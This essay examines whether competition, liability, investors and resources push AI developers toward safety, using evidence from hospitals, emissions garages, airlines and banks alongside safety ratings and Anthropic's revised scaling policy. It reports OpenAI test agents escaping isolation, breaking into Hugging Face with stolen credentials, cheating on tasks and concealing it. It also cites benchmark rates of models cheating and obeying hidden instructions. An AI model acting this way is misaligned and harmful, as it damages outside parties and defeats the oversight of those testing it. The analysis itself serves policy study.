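Suppose skimping on quality saves a seller 10 a year and the discount rate is 5%. If buyers always find out within the year, as Klein and Leffler assumed, a yearly profit of just over 0.50 is enough to deter skimping. If they have a 10% chance of finding out, the required profit rises to 5, and at 1% it rises to 50. Delay weakens reputation in much the same way. *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* (Shapiro, 1982) showed that reputation can work only imperfectly because it rewards good quality late.

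A new firm must deliver good products before buyers have any reason to trust it. In *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, Shapiro (1983) treated the premium buyers later pay as the return on this investment in reputation. An established developer therefore has more to lose from a scandal than a newcomer does.

AI developers meet several of these conditions. Customers generally know whose model they are using, pay for it continuously and can leave. Anthropic also earns a large margin on serving them, but it spends much of that money on research and training, and OpenAI runs at a loss. Most of what the two companies stand to lose is profit they hope to make later. Investors value that future profit highly. In September 2026, both companies were preparing to list their shares at valuations of more than a trillion dollars, according to the Council on Foreign Relations'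 *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*.

The weak point is *q*. A business notices within days if a model keeps breaking its software. Poor screening for help with biological weapons may go unnoticed for years, and the first sign could be a disaster. No realistic premium would be enough to make a purely profit-seeking developer screen properly.

Klein and Leffler add that if buyers can't tell which firm made a bad product, every firm in the industry loses sales. Similarly, one developer's accident could make the public distrust all AI.

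### Competition in hospitals and garages

English hospitals provide some of the best evidence that competition can save lives. Before 2006, family doctors generally sent patients to a local hospital, and public agencies negotiated prices with hospitals. From January 2006, doctors had to offer each patient a choice of five hospitals. The government also set a fixed price for each procedure and gave patients more information about waiting times and quality.

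*Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2011) compared 160 hospitals before and after the reform, some with many rivals nearby and others more isolated. Heart attack patients were more likely to die in the more competitive areas before the reform, and less likely to afterwards. In the 2013 version, survival was 2.3 percentage points higher at the hospitals facing the most competition than at those facing the least, with no detectable increase in cost, according to the American Economic Association's *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (2016). People having a heart attack rarely compare hospitals, so the improvements that attracted other patients probably helped them too.

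Competition had the opposite effect in the same health service a decade earlier. In the 1990s, hospitals competed mainly on price, and the agencies that paid them knew little about the quality of care. Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008), in *Competition and quality*, found that hospitals facing more competition had more heart attack deaths and shorter waiting times. They concluded that hospitals had cut unmeasured quality to improve waiting times, which everyone could see.

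Gaynor and colleagues stress the change in pricing. If the fixed price exceeds the cost of treating another patient, a hospital can gain patients only by offering something better. Economic theory gives no general prediction about quality when hospitals also compete on price. But patients' choice and information changed along with prices, so comparing the two periods can't show how much each change contributed. Most studies of Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, found that competition at fixed prices improved care, but a study of the Los Angeles area found more deaths where hospitals competed more.

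Fixed prices can also lead firms to compete in harmful ways. In New York State, private garages test cars' emissions at a price the government sets. Drivers want their cars to pass, while a strict test benefits everyone who breathes the air. A lenient garage can win years of repair work from a grateful customer. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so one more rival let through about one in every hundred cars that should have failed. The first rival had the largest effect, but the pass rate kept rising up to about the fifth.

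The effect was small, but its pattern suggests cheating. Garages that tested only company fleets, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when they had rivals nearby. The effect was clear for cars built from 1996 to 2000, whose tests were easier for mechanics to manipulate, and almost absent for newer cars. It was also absent for luxury cars, whose owners seldom shop around.

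New garages responded about four times as strongly to each rival as established ones did. They were stricter than established garages without competition, but Bennett and colleagues estimate that they became more lenient than established garages once they had about five rivals. Many new garages were struggling to survive, and 40% closed within a year.

Carmakers faced a similar temptation, and one study found more cheating on emissions where competition was fiercer. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes the study, which used data on cars' actual emissions. These were more reliable than laboratory results because Volkswagen's cars could detect laboratory tests.

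### Profits in airlines and banks

Competition may also affect safety by lowering profits. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, compared the yearly accidents of 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 with their operating margins the year before. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. For an average airline in the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

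That estimate just misses the usual standard of statistical significance. But the link was stronger and more precisely estimated when Rose compared each airline with itself over time. This makes it less likely that the link exists only because well-managed airlines are both more profitable and safer. The link seemed strongest for the smaller airlines in the sample, and Rose found no clear effect on accidents at the largest ones. Large airlines may have found it easier to raise money for maintenance, or regulators may have watched them more closely.

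Rose did not present this as a case for or against competition. The data show no rise in accident risk after the United States deregulated airline competition in 1978, though safety regulation continued. A later study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 found that they were safest when their results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past (BYU News, *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*). Each 10% gap between an airline's results and its profit goal was associated with a 7% lower likelihood of an accident. An airline close to its goal may be tempted to save a little on safety to reach it, like the runner just behind the leader in Stafford and colleagues' comparison.

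A bank also has something to lose if limited competition makes its licence valuable. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, argued that growing competition had reduced this value in the United States, leading banks to buy riskier assets and hold less capital. In a working paper of the same title, Keeley tested the idea on 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986 and found that banks whose licences had lost value took more risk. Deposit insurance added to the problem because it charged reckless and careful banks the same rate. Keeley's argument closely resembles Klein and Leffler's, with the value of the licence in place of the price premium.

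Boyd and de Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, reviewed the evidence and called it "mixed". They also described how weak competition can increase risk. A bank with few competitors can charge more for loans, and borrowers who pay more interest may take bigger gambles to cover it. In a later model, from *Competition and Risk Taking in Banking*, thin margins bring banks closer to failure, so they may choose safer loans, but the lost income destabilises them more than the safer loans protect them.

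| Market | What buyers could see | Who suffered from poor quality | What went with more competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| English hospitals after 2006 | Waiting times and some measures of care | Patients | Fewer deaths at the same cost |
| English hospitals in the 1990s | Mainly price and waiting times | Patients | More deaths and shorter waits |
| New York emissions tests | Whether the car passed | The public | More dirty cars passed |
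| American banks, 1970–86 | Little, and insured depositors had no need to look | Mainly the deposit insurer | More risk, though economists dispute how general this is |

Competition helped when buyers wanted the quality and could see at least some of it, and sellers couldn't attract them with lower prices instead. It did harm when buyers could see only part of what they were getting, or wanted something that hurt other people. Fixed prices alone don't explain the difference, since the New York garages had them too.

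The reliability of an AI model is fairly similar to the quality of hospital care after 2006, in that customers want it and soon notice when it is missing. But developers also compete hard on price, so they may spend less on whatever customers don't check. Screening for dangerous requests is more like an emissions test, because a user whom one model refuses can try another, and a developer that refuses less often keeps more of these users.

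The outside evaluators that test AI models may resemble the garages even more closely. An evaluator that depends on a developer for money or access has a reason to be lenient. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports that close ties between some evaluators and the industry have already led to distrust. If developers could choose among many evaluators, more competition among evaluators might weaken the tests.

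### What AI customers pay for

Anthropic is the most obvious test of whether AI customers pay for safety, because it has long presented itself as the careful developer and its sales have grown fast. But its newest model also ranked first for capability that autumn, so sales figures can't distinguish companies that chose Claude for its safety record from those that chose it for its coding ability.

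Customers' purchases suggest that they value capability more than a developer's reputation for care. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from its newest models, and customers quickly drop older models for newer ones, even though the company's reputation should help sell both. The gap between spending and traffic on Vercel, a platform for software developers, also suggests that customers pay high prices for difficult work but look for low prices on easy tasks.

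Buyers may not mean the same thing by safety as researchers do. According to Mills, some people see open-weight models as safer than the leading companies' models. A business that runs an open-weight model on its own machines keeps control of its data. But anyone with the weights can remove the model's safeguards, which worries many researchers.

Safety could still influence buyers without showing up in sales figures. A hospital or bank might reject every supplier that fails its security review, then choose the most capable of the rest. Each developer would then have a strong reason to pass the review but little reason to exceed its requirements. The review would also protect the public only to the extent that the buyer's interests matched the public's.

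Surveys can't show whether customers reward safety, because respondents can call it important without paying for it. When Ford charged extra for seat belts, only 2% of its customers bought them. For AI, the best evidence would be a lasting price difference between two equally capable models with different safety records. That is hard to observe because the leading models differ in ability and newer ones replace them within months. Until someone finds such a difference, Anthropic's growth is good evidence that a developer with a reputation for caution can succeed commercially, but only weak evidence that the reputation causes the success.

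### The Hugging Face intrusion and the courts

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models, one unreleased, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The models' agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, the library of open models. OpenAI said the agents reached Hugging Face's servers using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the agents were trying to cheat on the tasks OpenAI had given them, and they concealed what they were doing.

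Hugging Face had no part in the test and could not choose a more careful tester, so the damage it suffered is a hazard externality. OpenAI's customers had less reason to object, because the attack did not interrupt the products they were paying for. But it did give customers a reason to doubt that OpenAI's agents would stay within their limits if they let the agents into their own systems. This may be why OpenAI now advertises its newer model's results on a test based on the incident.

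California sued OpenAI on 16 November under the state's Unfair Competition Law. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company misled the public about the safety of its testing and let its agents into other organisations' systems without permission. The state also calls OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance, meaning that it harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. About 700 agents took part in an attack that lasted two and a half days, according to the allegations reported in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The state also alleges that OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

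California is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, which is about what OpenAI incurred in costs every six minutes in 2025. If the court instead counted each user OpenAI had misled, and there were 10 million of them, the total would be $50 billion. The total therefore depends far more on how the court counts violations than on the amount of each penalty.

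The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. By itself, this would be a weak deterrent. Suppose a firm gains 100 by skimping on precautions and has an even chance of getting caught. If it only has to hand back the 100 when caught, it still expects to come out 50 ahead. Removing that expected gain would take a further penalty of 100. The profits may also be hard to identify, since OpenAI has been losing money overall. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models could do more, because it would require precautions whether or not they were profitable.

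OpenAI replied that it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports since the incident. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, also objected that the state seemed to be singling out OpenAI for a problem that all the leading developers have found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. If a court accepted this as an excuse, each developer's duty would depend on how careful its rivals were, and they could all lower their standards together without breaking the law.

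OpenAI announced most of these improvements before California sued, so the suit did not cause those. Embarrassment, pressure from officials and fear of lawsuits may have contributed. Fifteen states demanded answers about the breach, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

OpenAI had responded to legal pressure before. In 2025 a lawsuit alleged that ChatGPT had guided a teenager to suicide. Bonta discussed the case with Sam Altman that September and said he was "encouraged" by how quickly the company was making changes, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). That case concerned harm to a user of a product that families could stop using. British Columbia's suit over a mass school shooting tests how far liability extends to people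 who don't use the product. The province alleges that OpenAI failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

The courts don't always push developers towards caution, since customers have also brought an antitrust suit over the companies' public support for a slowdown. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement showed that a lawsuit can cost a developer a great deal, but it concerned copyright and gave developers no reason to test their models more thoroughly.

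### When the harm is larger than the firm

According to Mills, some supporters of fast development, including President Trump, say civil or criminal liability gives companies a reason to make AI safe. But a court can't collect money that a company doesn't have, and the liability that Choi and colleagues recommend also depends on the firm being able to pay.

Imagine a precaution that lowers the yearly chance of an accident causing $1 trillion of damage from 0.2% to 0.1%. It prevents $1 billion of expected harm a year, so it is worth buying at any price below that. A firm that could lose the full trillion would pay up to $1 billion for it. If the firm could lose only $130 billion, it would pay at most $130 million, and a start-up with $5 billion would pay at most $5 million. In general, a firm that thinks only of its own money will pay up to

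(reduction in the chance of an accident) × (the smaller of the harm and what the firm can lose)

Higher damages don't help once an award is large enough to bankrupt the firm. If a court doubled what the start-up owed from $1 trillion to $2 trillion, the start-up would still lose only $5 billion.

A firm close to failure has even less reason to be careful. Suppose a developer will run out of money unless it releases its next model now. The release has a 30% chance of making the company worth $20 billion and a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected gain to its owners is $6 billion, and the expected harm to everyone is $10 billion. The owners still prefer to release, because they would lose the company if they waited. Rose mentions decisions near bankruptcy as one possible reason less profitable airlines had more accidents.

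A developer can lose more in a disaster than its victims can collect. A company with a market value of $1 trillion may hold only a tenth of that in cash, with the rest of its value coming from expected profits. A disaster could wipe out the whole trillion, which gives shareholders a strong reason to want precautions. But the expected profits would vanish, so victims could recover only the company's remaining assets. High valuations therefore improve deterrence more than compensation, and a poorly capitalised developer offers little of either.

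Small developers are not always more dangerous than large ones, because a start-up with little compute will often have a less capable model, which limits the harm it can do. The problem is greatest for a developer with a model near the frontier and little money. That combination is plausible now that followers trail by only a few months, especially if investors withdraw support from a developer that has already built a powerful system.

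Insurance can make a poorly funded developer pay for its risks in advance. If an insurer inspects its customers and charges careless ones more, even a firm that could never pay for a disaster saves money by being careful. This works only if the insurer can judge the risk and pay the claim, and Anthropic has warned that paying may be impossible after a catastrophe.

Insurance that charges every developer the same premium would pay for accidents without giving developers any reason to prevent them, which is the problem Keeley found in deposit insurance. Insurers may also exclude AI accidents from their ordinary policies because they can't estimate the cost. A rich developer would then have to pay for its own accidents, which should make it more careful. A poor developer would be no more careful than before, and its victims would have no insurer to compensate them.

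### What investors reward

Investors could restrain developers by refusing to fund careless ones, but so far they have more to gain from speed. Mills cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that more than $7 trillion will go into expanding AI over the next five years, and developers will have to outpace competitors to earn a return on that money.

In September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all supported slowing the development of the most advanced models. AI stocks fell that week. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations saw the market's reaction as a strong incentive against restraint, even for companies that sincerely believed in it. But Sam Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's plans to sell shares to the public, which suggests that a company's leaders can sometimes delay raising money from investors.

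The fall in share prices is weak evidence about how investors would treat a single careful developer. OpenAI and Anthropic had not yet listed their shares, so the losses fell on other companies, including some that profit from building data centres as fast as possible. The news also included frightening warnings about the technology, and investors may have expected stricter laws. A better test would be whether investors move their money to a developer's closest rival when only the developer has had an accident.

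Anthropic's prospectus is a poor guide to how much investors value care. Companies list risks partly so that shareholders can't later complain that they weren't warned. Anthropic described dangers as extreme as human extinction and still carried out the largest stock market listing on record. Buyers may have thought a catastrophe unlikely, or reasoned that refusing the shares would not protect them from one. If a disaster destroyed most of the economy, shares in a careful developer would be worth no more than shares in a careless one. Investors have a much better reason to press developers to prevent smaller accidents, because after one of those, customers could take their money to a competitor.

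## Do developers with more resources take more care?

Customers, courts and investors reward care unevenly, so safety depends a good deal on how each developer chooses to use its own money and chips. Several organisations now rate these choices. The ratings measure care imperfectly, but they allow a rough check of whether the developers with the most resources are also the most careful.

### What the ratings reward

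The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes the broadest rating, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), twice a year. The July edition covers nine developers. The institute's staff gather company documents, news reports and test results, and send each company a questionnaire. Seven outside experts then grade the companies from A to F in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance, and decide for themselves how much weight to give each of the 37 indicators. The overall score is the average across the six areas, where an A counts as 4.0 and an F as 0.

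Companies earn many of their marks for openness. Ten indicators concern information sharing, and one of these is whether the company answered the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire. Others record signatures on voluntary agreements. The institute concedes that it has trouble telling a secretive company from a careless one and has to take official reports as true. The nine indicators of current harm come closer to measuring results, since they include benchmark scores and each company's record of serious incidents. But the evidence stops on 3 June 2026, weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI came first for risk assessment in that edition because it tests for many kinds of risk and uses a range of outside testers. None of the six indicators behind that grade covers whether a test environment can contain the agents inside it.

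A narrower rating covers only what companies promise. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve companies' safety frameworks, the policies that set out how each company will handle catastrophic risks. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. "We will" scores higher than "we may consider", whether or not the company follows through. xAI, for example, promised in its framework to share test results, then released Grok 4 without the usual report on the model. Anthropic came first with only 34%, but that score is out of date because the company has since replaced its framework with one that drops its promise to pause, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains.

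Two newer ratings test the models themselves. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) measures how reliably a model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Gray Swan (2026), a security company, runs 17 benchmarks. Some of them test whether agents cheat at their tasks or obey malicious instructions hidden in what they read. Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself, but it also does private ones for developers.

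### Grades beside chips

The table sets the first two ratings beside Epoch AI's estimates of compute, which don't cover the last four developers.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | Future of Life Institute score, July 2026 | Stelling and colleagues' score for its framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 | 2.28 | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 | 2.01 | 20% |
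| Anthropic | 1.2 | 2.66 | 34% |
| Meta | 1.0 | 1.32 | 21% |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.6 | 0.65 | 16% |
| Z.ai | – | 0.88 | No framework |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.87 | No framework |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.47 | No framework |
| Mistral | – | 0.33 | No framework |

Among the first five, developers with more compute tend to get better grades. A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other. The correlation between compute and the institute's scores is 0.7. A random ranking of five developers would match the compute ranking at least this well about 12% of the time (14 of the 120 possible rankings). The correlation falls to 0.4 without xAI. It falls to −0.5 if Meta is also removed, because Anthropic has the least compute of the remaining three and the best grade. The link is therefore mostly a gap between three developers that score fairly well and two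 that don't.

A shortage of chips is a poor explanation for xAI's grade, since its owner, SpaceX, has enough chips to rent some to Anthropic. The institute's reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia are some of the richest companies in the world, but Microsoft's and Amazon's frameworks scored 18% and Nvidia's scored 16%. The framework of G42, a much smaller company from the United Arab Emirates, scored 24%, but SaferAI had helped to write it.

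The Chinese developers are a closer comparison. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai both release open weights and work under the same national rules. Alibaba Cloud belongs to one of China's largest technology companies and Z.ai is a far smaller specialist, yet their scores differ by 0.01. Z.ai answered the questionnaire and Alibaba didn't, which may have offset some of the effect of their difference in resources. DeepSeek, known for doing a lot with little compute, scored lower than both.

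Comparing each developer with itself over time, as Rose did with airlines, removes the effect of some permanent differences between developers. The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), gave xAI 1.17, Meta 1.10 and DeepSeek 1.02. By July, Meta's score had risen by 0.22, while xAI's had fallen by 0.52 and DeepSeek's by 0.55. But xAI had also stopped answering the questionnaire, and the institute had added a panel member and two indicators, on serious incidents and military use, so some of these changes may come from how the institute measures safety.

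Tests of behaviour rank developers in yet another order. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that in Gray Swan's test of cheating, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 4.1%, Grok 4.7 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. But two of Google's Gemini 4 models were the best at resisting hidden instructions, following them in only 2.3% and 2.5% of cases within 15 attacks. An open model from Nvidia followed them in 94.3% of cases, although Nvidia had helped Gray Swan develop 12 of the tracker's benchmarks. Google has ample resources to work on both problems, so its uneven results probably reflect which models it worked on and what it trained them to resist.

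### What else differs between the developers

Anthropic says it began as a safety research lab. That aim could have led directly to its good grades, and it could also have attracted staff and investors who wanted a careful developer to succeed. In that case, taking care would have brought in resources, rather than resources leading to more care. xAI is based in the same country and also sells access to its leading models, but it scores two points lower, which suggests that founders and managers matter a good deal.

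All four developers without a framework publish open weights. Mistral said that the institute's method doesn't suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The objection is partly fair, since a developer can't monitor a model that runs on other people's machines. But the inability to monitor it also endangers the public, and a company can still test an open model before releasing it. OpenAI trained its open model, gpt-oss, on biological and cyber tasks to see how dangerous someone else could make it, and published the results.

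Chinese developers tend to defer to government rules, while American ones publish their own policies. The institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation to reduce the resulting bias, but some probably remains. Z.ai reported testing a way to withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours, keeping a round-the-clock duty roster and holding an emergency drill. It had published neither a framework nor a whistleblower policy, however, and still received an F for governance. Strict law at home isn't enough for a good grade either, since Mistral is based in the European Union and came last.

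Experience at the frontier also matters, because the developers with the strongest models encounter dangerous capabilities first and have had longer to write policies for them. DeepSeek had no model among the ten most capable when the institute chose its companies. Nine developers are too few to separate the effects of money, founding aims, home country, open release and experience, especially when several of these go together. The correlation describes the present industry reasonably well, but we can't use it to predict what xAI or DeepSeek would do with twice as many chips.

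### Precautions that cost very little

The precautions that developers leave out are better evidence of the role of money. A whistleblower policy is cheap to publish, yet only Anthropic and OpenAI had published one by June 2026. Naming a senior executive to take charge of risk isn't expensive either, but Stelling and colleagues gave most of the twelve companies zero for this. They also gave seven companies zero for internal audit. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every point of governance would score 75%, but the median score is 20%. Google DeepMind scored 12%, which a tight budget can't explain given Google's profits.

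Rich developers also skip some costly tests. One is the human uplift trial, which measures how much a model helps people do harm by comparing volunteers who have access to it with others who don't. The Future of Life Institute found that no developer had run one on any of the flagship models the institute examined, though such trials would cost very little compared with the billions that the leading developers spend on compute.

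Money matters more for security. In its new policy, Anthropic treats RAND Security Level 4, a standard of protection against highly capable state hackers, as a recommendation for the whole industry. According to GovAI, Anthropic argues that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because it might otherwise fall behind. So even a developer that can afford a precaution may not pay for it unless its competitors do too.

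### What developers disclose about their spending

Spending would be a more direct measure of care than grades. The institute asked developers how many technical staff work mainly on safety research. Z.ai answered "10+" for a team that works on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from bypassing safeguards. OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects, and Anthropic and Meta also named teams, but none of the three gave a headcount. The institute also says that companies rarely disclose what they invest in protecting their models from theft.

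Developers disclosed a little more about testing time. OpenAI and one other developer reported that the longest continuous access they gave an outside tester before release was between two and three weeks. Many of OpenAI's own staff had begun using the model before its outside tests finished. That order protects customers better than it protects anyone an agent might harm from inside the company.

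OpenAI made the best-known promise about spending in July 2023, when it said it would devote, over four years, 20% of the compute it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control AI much more intelligent than people. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke the team up. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received the promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

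The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the compute secured by mid-2023. A fifth of the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2023 would have been just over 1% of what it used two years later. The promise would have been larger if "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. If OpenAI had instead promised a share of whatever compute it had at any given time, the amount would have grown with the company.

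OpenAI's foundation has since committed $25 billion to curing disease and to what it calls AI resilience, and promised in March 2026 to invest at least $1 billion of this within a year. Part of that will support independent testing and safety research, but these commitments don't show how much the company spends on making its own models safe.

### Fixed costs and many users

Much safety work costs about the same however many customers a developer has. The developer must test each new model for dangerous abilities, guard the weights against theft and build a system to watch for misuse. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House has set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors. Auditing a small company may cost somewhat less than auditing OpenAI, but the cost won't fall in proportion to sales.

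Suppose this work costs $100 million a year, a figure invented for illustration. That would be about 0.15% of revenue for Anthropic, whose revenue is running at $68 billion a year, and 50% for a start-up with annual revenue of $200 million.

Whether the start-up *should* pay depends on the kind of harm. If the work prevents $2 of harm per user from bad advice or leaked data, it prevents $1 billion of harm at a developer with 500 million users but only $20 million at a start-up with 10 million. The start-up would be spending $100 million to prevent $20 million of harm, so a cheaper precaution would be better. A biological attack, however, needs only one user, and the expected damage depends much more on what the model can do than on how many people use it. If the same work prevents $1 billion of expected damage at either company, both should do it, but only the larger one can easily pay for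 it.

A large developer can take more care and still cause more total harm. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports Gray Swan's warning that agents meet chances to cheat many times a day in ordinary work, so even a low rate adds up. If 10,000 agents each meet ten such chances a day and cheat 0.8% of the time, they cheat 800 times a day. At Grok 4.7's rate, fewer than 160 agents would cheat as often. Safety grades leave out this difference in scale. A developer with a hundred times as many users as its rival has to fail a hundredth as often to do the same damage.

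Small developers can avoid some of the fixed cost by sharing it. For instance, Gray Swan lets anyone reuse its results, and a start-up can use a published test for much less than it would cost to invent one. Open weights spread the cost less helpfully, because each business that runs the model has to provide its own monitoring. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, argued that these businesses need to know the model has reasonable alignment built in. Many of them will have even less money for safety than the model's developer.

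## How have developers changed their safety commitments in response to rivals?

Developers write most of their safety policies voluntarily, so they can rewrite them when their circumstances change. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions issued by July 2026. Developers have weakened some promises, citing competitors as the reason, but they have also made their policies stricter, sometimes soon after a rival did the same.

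### The promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic became the first company to publish a framework for catastrophic risks, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy consisted of if-then commitments. For example, if a model could help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to add stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level. It described levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above largely undefined, because the models that would need them were still several generations away. It wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind, in a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

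Anthropic turned on its level 3 safeguards in May 2025. Earlier that month, it had narrowed their security requirements, which no longer covered sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a foreign state. It justified the change without referring to rivals, arguing that an unguarded model was more likely to reach large numbers of people through a jailbreak (a way of getting a model past its safeguards) than through theft by an employee.

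Rivals were central to version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic removed the language implying that it would pause, stopped specifying safeguards two levels ahead, and dropped a promise to make a full written case for safety once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. In return, it promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that add significant risk. It also began publishing a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals, on which it will grade itself. The changes withdrew promises about future models but left the level 3 safeguards on existing models in place.

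Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives the main reason for the change. If one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. PC Gamer reported that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

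But Anthropic conceded in the same document that this situation had not yet arisen, so it was acting on a forecast. It also had other reasons. In a post announcing the change, it said that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that governments had been slow to act. It also doubted that any company could meet the highest requirements alone. RAND had judged the strictest level of security "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. GovAI, a research nonprofit in London, pointed out that the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger heavy costs or a pause.

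Models of AI races only partly support Anthropic's main argument. In Gan's model of three developers, one that nearly stopped its capability research alone achieved about 27% of the benefit of a rule binding all three. This effect is small but still makes the world safer, whereas Anthropic made the stronger claim that a lone pause could make the world less safe. That could be true if its safety research and influence on rivals and governments are worth more than the time a pause would gain, but Anthropic is poorly placed to judge this impartially.

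#### What the critics objected to

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought it better for Anthropic to withdraw its promises openly than to break them quietly later. But people had relied on those promises, thezvi argued, and breaking them made future agreements harder, both with Anthropic and between developers and governments. Oliver Habryka, whom thezvi quotes, called the old policy unworkable and agreed with abandoning it, but still wanted Anthropic held accountable for having made the promises.

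On the day Anthropic released the new policy, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He admitted that readers could easily have thought the policy was more binding than that. thezvi objected that the old exception applied only when a rival had crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Under version 3, Anthropic may cross a threshold first. This matters because the first developer to do so can't argue that the danger already exists.

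GovAI also disliked the change at first, mainly because it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have drawn public attention to the danger in a way that a Risk Report cannot. But GovAI came to prefer an honest withdrawal to the alternatives, which were to pause and fall behind, or to keep the promise and later use its exception. The exception would have given Anthropic an incentive to argue that it was adding little risk, even when that was untrue. GovAI still thought Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises with little downside, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

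### How competitor clauses work

Anthropic's old exception was a competitor clause. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., GovAI, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with a safety framework in October 2025 had stated or implied a similar clause.

| Company | Since | When it might accept weaker safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 for an "extreme emergency", broadened in October 2024 | A rival reaches a threshold without equivalent safeguards, "because the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small" |
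| OpenAI | April 2025 | A rival releases a highly capable system without "comparable safeguards" |
| Google DeepMind | February 2025, reworded that September | Its model is not "meaningfully different from other publicly available models that have weaker security" |
| Meta | February 2025 | The threat could occur without "this particular model" |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | The model adds little "over and above currently available tools and information", including open-weight models |
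| Amazon | February 2025 | The model gives no material help "in excess of other publicly available research or existing tools" |

Microsoft's and Amazon's wording implies a comparison with rivals but does not clearly commit either company to making one. Meta does not explain how it applies its test. Only Anthropic and OpenAI justify the practice in their frameworks.

All six consider a model's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what is already available. Williams and colleagues consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general. European transport regulators, for instance, require a new system to be at least as safe as the best existing ones. The measure becomes a problem when the baseline is a careless competitor. An airline could hardly persuade its regulator to accept weaker safety measures by pointing out that another airline had killed more passengers.

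#### Why a rival's carelessness is a poor guide

Before using such a clause, a developer has to establish that the rival's model is as capable as its own. Developers struggle to assess even their own models' capabilities. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 safeguards while it was still determining whether the model needed them. A rival's published test results may be incomplete or exaggerated, and a developer that believes them may relax its safeguards in response to a threat that doesn't exist.

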